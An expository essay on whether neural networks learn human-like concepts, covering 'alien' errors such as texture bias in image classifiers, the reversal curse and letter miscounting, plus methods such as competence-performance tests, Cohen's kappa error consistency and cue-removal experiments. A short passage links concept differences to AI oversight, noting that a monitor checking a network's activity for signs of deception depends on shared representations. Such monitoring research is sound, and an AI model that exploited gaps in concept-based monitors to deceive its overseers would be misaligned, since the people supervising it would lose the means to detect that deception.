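# What alien failures show about whether neural networks share human concepts

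## The argument from strange errors to alien concepts

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They recognise images, hold conversations and write software, often as well as people do. They also make errors, called alien failures, that people with similar ability rarely or never make. Three of these failures have become standard examples.

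Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave an image-recognition network a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. The network's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, whereas people see a cat.

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise. But when Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name Cruise (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023).

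Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. Many models now get that question right, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of it.

These errors may have separate, ordinary causes, or they may show that networks use concepts unlike ours even when their answers are right. The difference matters because much research on keeping AI systems under human control depends on finding human concepts inside them.

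### What a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. It does this through a series of layers that multiply and add. The multipliers, called weights, start out random. A training program then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats these steps with further examples, millions or billions of times. The desired output for an image classifier is a label that a person attached to a photograph, and for a language model it is the next piece of a text.

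A network learns to label wolves from example photographs, without a definition of a wolf. Any property that separates the wolf photographs from the rest works equally well in training, including snow if most of the wolves stand in it. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a network that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background.

The pieces of text are tokens, which are common runs of letters that may be whole words or parts of words. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but the split changes if the word has capitals or follows a space or bracket. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across the variants they tried. The network receives a code number for each token, not its letters.

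As an input passes through the network's layers, it produces a pattern of activity, which is the network's representation of the input. The pattern is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a position in space and see which inputs lie close together. A concept is a representation that groups things together and that the system uses to recognise them, draw inferences about them and act on them. A network might carry information about wolves in its activity without using it, in which case it would have a representation of wolves but not the concept.

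Using a word correctly is not enough to show which concept the speaker has. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a momentary stage of a rabbit, or an undetached part of one, and everything the linguist sees the speaker do fits all three. When both speakers are human, their similar bodies and experiences make the odd readings unlikely. We have much less reason to rule out such readings for a chatbot, even if it writes good English.

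### The argument step by step

Different writers defend different stretches of the argument from strange errors. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Networks make errors that people do not make.
2. These errors come from the concepts the networks have learned, and not from the format of the input, the workings of memory or the design of the test.
3. The errors will not disappear as systems improve.
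4. So the concepts that networks learn differ from human ones.
5. Methods that assume shared concepts will therefore fail where it matters.

If people do not make these errors, and if the errors come from learned concepts, then today's networks already have concepts that differ from ours in some respect. The forecast that the errors will last is meant to extend this conclusion to future systems, the ones that worry people most.

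The claim that networks make errors people don't is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the difference is in how weird the mistakes are rather than how many there are. Human errors cluster at the edge of what somebody knows, get worse with tiredness, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A language model, they say, might be as likely to slip on a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and do both with equal confidence. This is an impression rather than a count, and some of the oddities they list turn out to be fairly human. Models change their answers when a question is reworded, but so do people in opinion polls. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports that when networks confidently labeled images that look like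 nonsense, people could guess those labels well above chance. Each error therefore needs to be checked against what people do before it is called alien.

Most of the dispute is about where the errors come from. The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* imagines two systems that are alike except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, nobody would infer that the second forms concepts in an alien way, because it never received the colour. Counting letters looks like a similar case, since language models receive tokens rather than letters, and *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) explains the counting errors this way. That explanation may be incomplete, because in the tests of *CharBench* (2025), counting accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurs in the word and had weaker correlations with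 properties of the tokenization.

The failure with Tom Cruise's mother may be one of memory. Berglund and colleagues note that a model can reverse the fact when it is in the prompt. The problem therefore lies in what training stored or in retrieving it, and calling that a defect in a concept requires a further argument.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for inferring non-human concepts from non-human errors. It defines a concept as a set of rules that sorts cases, and an interpretation of the concept as any function that marks each relevant string of text as a valid or invalid use. Let H be the set of interpretations that people hold, both the correct one and the mistaken ones. H is small. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An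 examiner can therefore pick a minimal set of questions, called a keystone, that only the correct interpretation in H answers without error. Let L be the set of interpretations that language models can hold. The same questions are a valid test of models if L is the same as H. If L contains stranger mistakes, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

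Mancoridis and colleagues then tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an instance of the concept under given constraints, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether an example was a true instance, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (the published rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). These results support the step to non-human concepts only if people who understood the concepts would avoid such failures. Mancoridis and colleagues judge that they would, but they base this on examples rather than on the scores of a human control group, which weakens the argument.

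Their framework also weakens exam results as an objection to the argument. If models can misunderstand in ways that people cannot, a high score on a human exam is poor evidence that the concepts behind it are human.

It is unclear whether the errors will last, and the evidence so far is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues retrained one standard network on pictures with scrambled textures, and its preference for shape in images where shape and texture conflict rose from 22% to 81%. The failure on the strawberry question has been only partly fixed. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the claim that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same summaries of the world, including human concepts, draws on a curve by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. On this curve, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones fall into a "valley of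 confused abstractions" because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Closer to human level, the concepts become recognisable again, and beyond it they may diverge from ours. If so, the familiar failures would fade as models improve, and other differences would appear later, in systems whose work people are less able to check. The curve is a conjecture, but it shows that predicting the errors will disappear is different from predicting the concepts will converge for good.

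Some people conclude that neural networks have alien concepts without arguing from strange errors. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, says bluntly that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". It adds that the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, are very likely "incredibly alien". The passage offers no experiment to support this, so the strange errors matter as one of the few ways to check the claim against evidence.

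The last step of the argument is that differences in concepts make methods fail. Rane and colleagues, in *Concept Alignment*, illustrate this with a child and an adult dividing juice. Young children believe that a tall thin glass holds more than a short wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult may both want a fair division and still quarrel, because the child has no concept of volume. Rane, Sucholutsky, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, formalize the point using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people want from what they do. They show that neglecting the concepts people use can lead to systematic errors about their values. The argument needs a stronger result than this, because two systems may differ over a concept in a way that a given method never relies on.

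### Four respects in which two systems can share a concept

"Sharing a concept" covers at least four things, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Two systems may rely on the same cues, which are the properties of the input, such as shape, texture or colour, used to classify it. The network that relied on snow could classify nearly every photograph in a collection as a zoologist would while using entirely different cues. Ordinary accuracy scores will not reveal this difference, but pictures in which cues conflict will, such as the cat with elephant skin.

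They may also agree about which things fall under the concept (its extension) and about which changes to an input leave their representation of it the same (invariances). A test set measures agreement on only a sample of the extension, often one close to the training examples. Buckner describes the best-known case of disagreement outside a test set, in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after the image was altered by an amount no person can see. Such altered images bear on invariance, as do pairs of inputs that look different to people but that a network represents similarly. The classification questions of Mancoridis and colleagues test extension more directly.

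Another question is whether a network uses the same representation of a concept in every context. A person who has the concept of a slant rhyme, an approximate rhyme, uses the same idea to define it, write one and spot one. The reversal failure raises the possibility that a network stores "Tom Cruise's mother" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" as separate habits and not as one fact about two people. Mancoridis and colleagues ran a more general test. They had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. A model with a foreign but consistent notion of slant rhyme would give matching answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did so in under 2%. The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same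 idea. But the test measures only answers, and a model might write a bad rhyme for reasons unrelated to its idea of one.

Finally, two systems may place a concept in the same relations to other concepts. Wolves, for example, are animals, similar to dogs and dangerous to sheep. Inside a network such relations can show up as geometry, as when "man" stands to "king" roughly as "woman" stands to "queen". Researchers can compare the pattern of similarities in a network with that in another network or in people. This is the most direct evidence of the four because it comes from representations rather than errors, but Rane and colleagues warn in *Concept Alignment* that a matching geometry does not guarantee that a network uses the concepts as people do. The miscounted r fits best here, if it fits any of the four. A model that gets it wrong may correctly relate strawberries to fruit and jam, and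 lack only a dependable link from the word to its spelling.

Since a concept can be shared in some of these respects and not others, sharing can be partial, as it is between people. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, another thinks of a sour green one, and they still manage to buy apples together. They may coordinate less well when the concept is "love" or "democracy". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a gap between human and model performance doesn't prove that the model lacks a capacity, as is commonly inferred, because capacities vary by degree even among people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits these models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, and rejects both the view that they think like humans and the view that they understand nothing.

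If sharing a concept is a matter of degree, a network's concepts almost certainly differ from ours in some way, and knowing only that is of little use to an engineer. An engineer needs to know how they differ, by how much, and what a particular method requires. A monitor that checks a network's activity for signs of deception needs the same representation to be active whenever the system deceives somebody, but it could still work if some of the cues that activate the representation are odd. An instruction to protect people requires the network to apply "people" to the right things, even in situations unlike any training example.

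## When an error is evidence about a concept

An error is evidence about a network's concepts only if the error would have been less likely if the network shared human concepts. A network may misclassify a picture because it received a different picture from the one people saw, or give a wrong answer because the response format didn't allow the right one. Psychologists who study infants and animals faced this problem long before neural networks could label photographs, and their way of handling it works well for networks too.

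### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain what it can do. Performance is how it behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. A person who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses may know the grammar but run out of working memory.

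Firestone gives the example of what babies know about gravity. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what will happen to them. This could be because they don't know that unsupported objects fall, or because they have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists devised a test that didn't require babies to grip anything. They showed babies a puppet show in which an object either rested on a surface or floated with nothing under it, and measured how long they looked. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. They did know that unsupported objects fall, even though their everyday behaviour hadn't shown it.

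The same reasoning can confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers never learn to speak, but this may only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. His vocal tract could not explain this failure, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

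*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. A defender of a model could abuse the distinction by blaming any failure on an unspecified obstacle. Firestone asks researchers who infer a deep difference from behaviour to test for such obstacles, or to argue that they don't matter in that case. Anyone who blames an obstacle should likewise say what it is, remove it, and show that the error goes away.

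### Four places where an error can arise

The system may make an error because its input differs from a person's. Human vision is sharp in the centre and blurry and nearly colour-blind at the edges, while a network may get every part of an image at the same resolution. A language model gets tokens rather than the letters a reader sees. Researchers can test this explanation by giving both systems the same input, for example by blurring pictures as the eye does before the network processes them, or by giving a language model each letter of a word separately. If the error disappears, the difference in input caused it.

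The system may also have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it, or have stored it in a form that works in only one direction. Researchers can test for this by putting the fact in the prompt, so the system doesn't have to recall it. The failure with Tom Cruise's mother goes away under this test. People also often recall things better in the order they learned them, so this kind of failure may not be alien.

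To test whether an error comes from the concept itself, an experiment has to change only the cases, keeping the same kind of input, memory demands and answer format. The useful cases are those where the human concept and the one the network may have learned instead would lead to different answers. For the network that attached the label "wolf" to snow, these would be wolves on grass and sheep in snow, photographed with the same camera and labelled from the same list.

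Finally, an error may arise when the network turns its internal state into an answer. Many image classifiers must pick from a fixed list of labels and cannot output "a cat with the skin of an elephant". Firestone points out that if one person looks at Michelangelo's *David* and says "man" while another says "marble", we don't conclude that they have radically different vision. Researchers can test for this kind of error by changing how answers are collected. They can check the network's second and third choices, train a probe on its internal activity, or make people choose from the network's list, which is how people guessed the labels of the nonsense images mentioned earlier. Critics of the texture experiments have raised a related worry about the icons that people clicked to answer.

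Interpreting language models' errors requires the same care. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do, and that asking a model a question is not the same as measuring the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

These sources of error are not fully independent. A network trained only on sharp images may come to rely on fine detail, so that its input shapes its concept. Giving it blurred images afterwards would show what else it can use, but not that fine detail was never part of the concept.

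### How far an error should shift belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a given error should change somebody's mind. Let D be the hypothesis that a network's concept differs from the human one in some stated respect, M the hypothesis that it matches, and E the error. Then

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | M) × P(M)]

Suppose we start at even odds, so P(D) and P(M) are both 0.5. The error has probability 0.9 if the concepts differ. It has probability 0.6 if they match, because the network receives its input in an unusual form that would often produce the error anyway. The probability that the concepts differ then rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, because the error was likely either way.

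Suppose researchers correct the unusual input and the error persists. If that input was the main reason to expect the error from a system with matching concepts, P(E | M) might fall to 0.1. Starting again from even odds, belief that the concepts differ becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the error had disappeared instead, that belief would have dropped to 10%.

These numbers are invented, but the calculation illustrates three points. How bizarre an error looks matters only if it makes the error harder to explain with matching concepts. Removing the wrong barrier doesn't help, so if the error came from a restricted list of labels, fixing the input would leave belief at about 60%. Repeated errors add up only if they are independent. Five independent errors, each as weak as the one above, would raise belief to 88%, but five hundred pictures that fool the network through the same input barrier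 provide little more evidence than one.

P(E | M) can also change when somebody finds an obstacle that nobody had considered. Firestone's own example of a difference that survives fair testing was judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks stayed at or near chance on such problems, and on one problem a million training examples did not help, although people need about six. Poor eyesight, restricted labels and stimuli tailored to humans could not explain the gap. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, took a standard network that had already learned to classify photographs and trained it on 28,000 examples of each problem. It reached high accuracy on all of them. The two systems still differed in how many examples they needed, but even this is hard to interpret, because the people in such experiments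 have a lifetime of visual experience.

### Comparing errors image by image

Two systems can make equally many errors and never make the same one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), therefore measure error consistency, which is the extent to which two observers go wrong on the same images. They first count how often the observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will agree at a rate of

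c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters, corrects the observed agreement c_obs for this:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Kappa is 0 when two observers agree as often as expected by chance, 1 when they agree perfectly, and negative when they agree less than expected by chance. If two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images, we would expect them by chance to both be right on 64 and both be wrong on four, for agreement on 68. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, and they are both wrong on eight images instead of four.

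In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. For example, kappa would be 0.25 if one observer copied a quarter of the responses.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. On images whose shape and texture conflict, kappa was 0.33 between people and 0.62 between networks. Between people and networks, it was close to zero on both these images and line drawings. A network modelled on the primate visual system was no more consistent with people than an ordinary one (0.066 against 0.068). Networks that were more accurate on photographs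 were also more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or images with conflicting shape and texture.

The networks failed on the same images as each other, and these were mostly not the images on which people failed. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. High consistency between people and networks would not have proved that they use the same strategy, because two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps. The low consistency also doesn't show where the strategies differ, which could be at any of the four places.

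Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 images its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the reported gap between people and machines on a widely used benchmark. When they reanalysed that benchmark, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with networks, but many differences between individual networks were too small to trust. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

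Kappa can't be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other. A network that is right 95% of the time can't score above about 0.22 against a person who is right 70% of the time, even if it fails only on images that the person also gets wrong. A low score may then reflect only the network's higher accuracy.

Later image models have moved closer to people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these averages over 17 sets of distorted or otherwise altered images:

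| Observer | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

Other researchers had suggested that Imagen did well because it had learned to generate images rather than just label them, an explanation based on how its knowledge is organised. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels. When they blurred the images given to OpenCLIP, without retraining the model, it overtook Imagen. The best amount of blur roughly matched the filtering that human vision applies to an image shown for 200 milliseconds. A good part of the gap therefore came from the images the networks received.

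This does not quite show that the networks' concepts are human-like. With sharp images, OpenCLIP relies on details that people can't use in a brief glance, and blurring removes them. The model may have recognised objects in a human-like way all along, or blurring may just prevent it from using the cues that make it differ from people. Wolff and colleagues think some of the conflict is unavoidable, since a machine with better than human accuracy must use features that people do not. *LAION-C* (2025), a test built from harder distortions, supports this. The best models match or beat people on it, but their error consistency with people ranges from 0 to 0.4.

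The difficulty of the images also matters. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how much they reduced human accuracy. On the hardest images, people were guessing and agreed little even with each other, so a network's failure to agree with them is not evidence about its concepts. On moderately difficult images, several models came close to the human level on a stricter measure of agreement, based on whether two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong label. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but none agreed with people about which images are hard as much as people agreed with each other.

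All the networks in the table date from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems have been tested on a richer task, describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) follows a decade of such models and finds that recent ones come close to the top-ranked human describers and still make only one of the error types it tracked. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) examines which objects matter most to a description. Nineteen models picked the same most important object as people in 57% to 65% of scenes, whereas people agreed with each other in 73%. So a model's description can be nearly as good as a person's but emphasise different things. The remaining gap is modest, and it may reflect what the models mention as much as what they recognise.

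### What makes a comparison fair

Funke and colleagues give a checklist of five points for experiments that compare people with machines:

1. Isolate the property in question, since two systems usually differ in many ways at once.
2. Align the conditions of the test, and state any differences that remain.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires.
4. Test whether the finding holds on other tasks and data.
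5. Resist the habit of treating the human way of doing something as the only way.

Funke and colleagues show why people and networks should be tested under aligned conditions. They revisited an earlier finding that had suggested the two recognise objects differently. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses, whereas the accuracy of networks had seemed to decline gradually. The experimenters had selected the patches using human responses. When Funke and colleagues instead selected patches using a network's responses, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

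An example of the third point is a still picture of coiled patterns that appear to rotate. Researchers found that a network reproduces this illusion. In people, the illusion depends on blinks and small eye movements, which the network does not have, so the network must produce it differently.

Ying and colleagues focus more on the human side of the comparison. They distinguish human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like ones, which also show similar errors and similar uncertainty. Their most basic recommendation is to measure human-likeness against people's actual responses, because many tests use answer keys that nobody has checked against those responses. They gave 117 people questions from nine common tests of social and common-sense reasoning, and the participants matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time. One question asked whether it is supportive to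 say that there is nothing wrong with discussing a woman's art. The official answer was "unsupportive", but the participants' average rating was 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive, so a model marked wrong on such a question may have answered much as people do.

They also recommend comparing models with the whole distribution of human answers when people disagree. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% another, scoring models against a single correct label would count the minority's answer as a machine error.

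Gathering human data badly can be nearly as misleading as not gathering any. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a classifier that was claimed to surpass human accuracy on the basis of a single human annotator. They advise researchers to match the trials given to people and machines, run a pilot to check that people understand the task, and report how much participants vary. Without such checks, researchers can easily end up comparing a machine with an idealised person. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", in which critics score other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. The potemkin experiments are open to this objection because they had no human control group.

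### Correct answers from a different concept

Errors can make a shared concept look alien, but correct answers can also mislead, by making a network seem to share a concept it lacks. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell whether an image contained a closed outline or only open lines. It was right 99.95% of the time, while people were right about 88% of the time. Accuracy that high would naturally suggest that the network had learned what a closed shape is.

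They then changed the images without training the network further. The network still did well with outlines that had more sides and with curved outlines that were not too large. But when the lines had a different width or colour, its accuracy fell almost to chance. People who saw white lines instead of black ones were right about 91% of the time. Whatever the network had learned depended on line width and colour, which have nothing to do with whether an outline is closed.

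A further experiment showed how such a shortcut could work. The researchers trained another network that could use only small patches of the image, 33 by 33 pixels, so it could not follow an outline around. It still reached close to 90% accuracy. It looked for the loose end of a short line, because in the training images short lines with loose ends occurred only in open outlines. The original network's rule remained unknown, but it was probably different, since that network succeeded on altered images where looking for loose ends fails.

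The distinction between competence and performance applies even here. Funke and colleagues acknowledge that failing on the altered images does not prove that the network lacked the concept, because an unfamiliar line width might have disrupted an earlier stage of processing. One could test this by training the network to handle varied lines in an unrelated task, then checking whether it recognises closed outlines drawn with them.

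The original score was weak evidence that the concepts match. If a correct answer has probability 0.95 when concepts match and 0.9 when they differ, then by Bayes' rule a correct answer raises belief in a match from 50% to only 51%. More questions of the same kind will not help much, because a shortcut that works on one of them tends to work on the rest. A correct answer is informative in cases where the likely shortcuts would fail, and errors are most informative in those same cases.

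## Texture bias and the cues behind image categories

In an ordinary photograph, a cat has both its outline and its fur, so a network can use either to label it correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made the cat with elephant skin to separate the two cues. Other studies had found that networks could still classify images whose overall shape had been destroyed, as long as the texture survived, and that they did badly on sketches, which have shape without texture. These findings didn't fit the view, held by many researchers at the time, that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

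### The cue-conflict experiment

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur, while textures for manufactured objects were often pictures filled with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

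They combined the pictures by style transfer. This method adjusts an image step by step until it produces roughly the same features in the same places as the object photograph and matches the texture picture in how often small features occur together, wherever they occur. They made 1,280 images this way, nearly all with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

The whole study had nine experiments, with 97 observers and 48,560 trials. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the researchers translated the networks' answers into the same 16 categories.

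| Observer | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out every answer that matched neither cue. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

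There can be many omitted answers, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded in 2018 that people and networks use "fundamentally different classification strategies", and "texture bias" became the usual name for the difference. But their experiments also showed that the bias was not built into the design of the networks. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right label among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of these stylised pictures. The same design trained on the stylised pictures reached 79.0%, and its shape bias was 81%, up from 22% with ordinary training.

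Another comparison suggests why ordinary training hadn't produced this result. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70% on ordinary ImageNet photographs by the same top-five measure, but only 10% when trained and tested on stylised pictures. Local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training on them does little to make a network learn whole shapes.

### Where the bias comes from

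Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They used figures that psychologists devised in the 1970s, in which many small copies of one letter form a large version of another. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small one. Texture bias therefore had to come from how networks were trained, rather than from difficulty learning shape.

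Random cropping was one cause of texture bias. Programmers usually train image networks on random crops, which add variety but may cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop often cuts off most of an object's outline and leaves its texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

Altering the look of the training photographs had a larger effect and didn't require paintings. With random crops and distorted colours, shape bias was 25.8%. Adding blur raised it to 30.7%, and adding noise raised it to 36.1%. It reached 48.7% when each crop also had to cover at least 64% of the photograph, and 62.2% with more frequent alterations and longer training. People see objects in dim light, in fog and out of the corner of the eye, but ImageNet photographs are mostly sharp and well lit. *Adopting a human developmental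 visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) pursues the same idea with training that imitates how human vision develops.

The change lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and a network that ignored their coats would confuse them. Relying on texture may therefore be a sensible way to do the task the network was given.

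Changing the architecture mattered less. Replacing convolution, which applies the same small filters across an image, with attention, which lets each location draw on others nearby, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Changing the training task also had an effect, but in the clearest comparison the gain came from altering the photographs. A network that learned to match differently altered versions of one photograph had a shape bias of 37.0%, while one trained on ordinary labels with the same alterations had 40.4%.

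Hermann and colleagues also trained probes to identify either the shape or the texture of the conflict images from the internal activity of texture-biased networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape became harder to identify in the layers closest to the output. These networks contained a lot of information about shape but used little of it in their answers, although a probe can pick up traces that a network never organised into anything like a shape.

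### What is wrong with the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the original experiment. First, the texture cue was not pure, because style transfer also carried over colours and pieces of outline. In an image of a boat with the texture of a chair, for example, parts of chairs remain visible. Second, the method spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence from every part of an image receives much more evidence for the texture category. Third, people answered by clicking icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

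In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed the cues to 88 people and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures. If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, their choice of the shape is weak evidence that they prefer shape.

Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a system recognises either shapes or textures. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The baseline ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues gave the shape label for 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture label for 48.4%, so it gave neither for about 40% of them. Anything that makes a network worse at recognising textures will raise its shape bias, even if the network learns nothing new about shape.

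Burgert and colleagues' deeper complaint is that a cue-conflict test measures which cue a system follows when cues conflict, and that need not be the cue it depends on. If you heard Anna's voice while looking at Ben, you would probably say it was Ben, but you might still recognise Anna on the telephone. To find out how much you rely on faces, we would have to cover them and count your mistakes.

### Removing one cue at a time

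Burgert and colleagues did this with images. They used 800 photographs, 50 in each of the 16 categories, and removed cues in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
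- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from written category names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives each observer's accuracy as a share of its accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | With texture reduced | Without colour |
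|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 did fairly well with reduced texture but very poorly when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture, so its better scores must come from training, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues.

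The comparison between cues is less secure than the paper's title suggests, because the tests removed more of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. We would therefore expect a network that relied equally on both cues to lose more accuracy from the shuffle. The filter does remove something important, since the same architecture trained on satellite images lost a lot of accuracy when it was applied. But the figures of 80% and 28% can't show which cue matters more to ResNet-50.

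Comparisons between people and networks are safer because both saw the same altered images. When texture was reduced, the standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost 2%. The network relied on texture more than people do, but it also relied more on local shape, global shape and colour. Its weakness therefore seems to be less a bias towards one cue than a general sensitivity to losing any of them.

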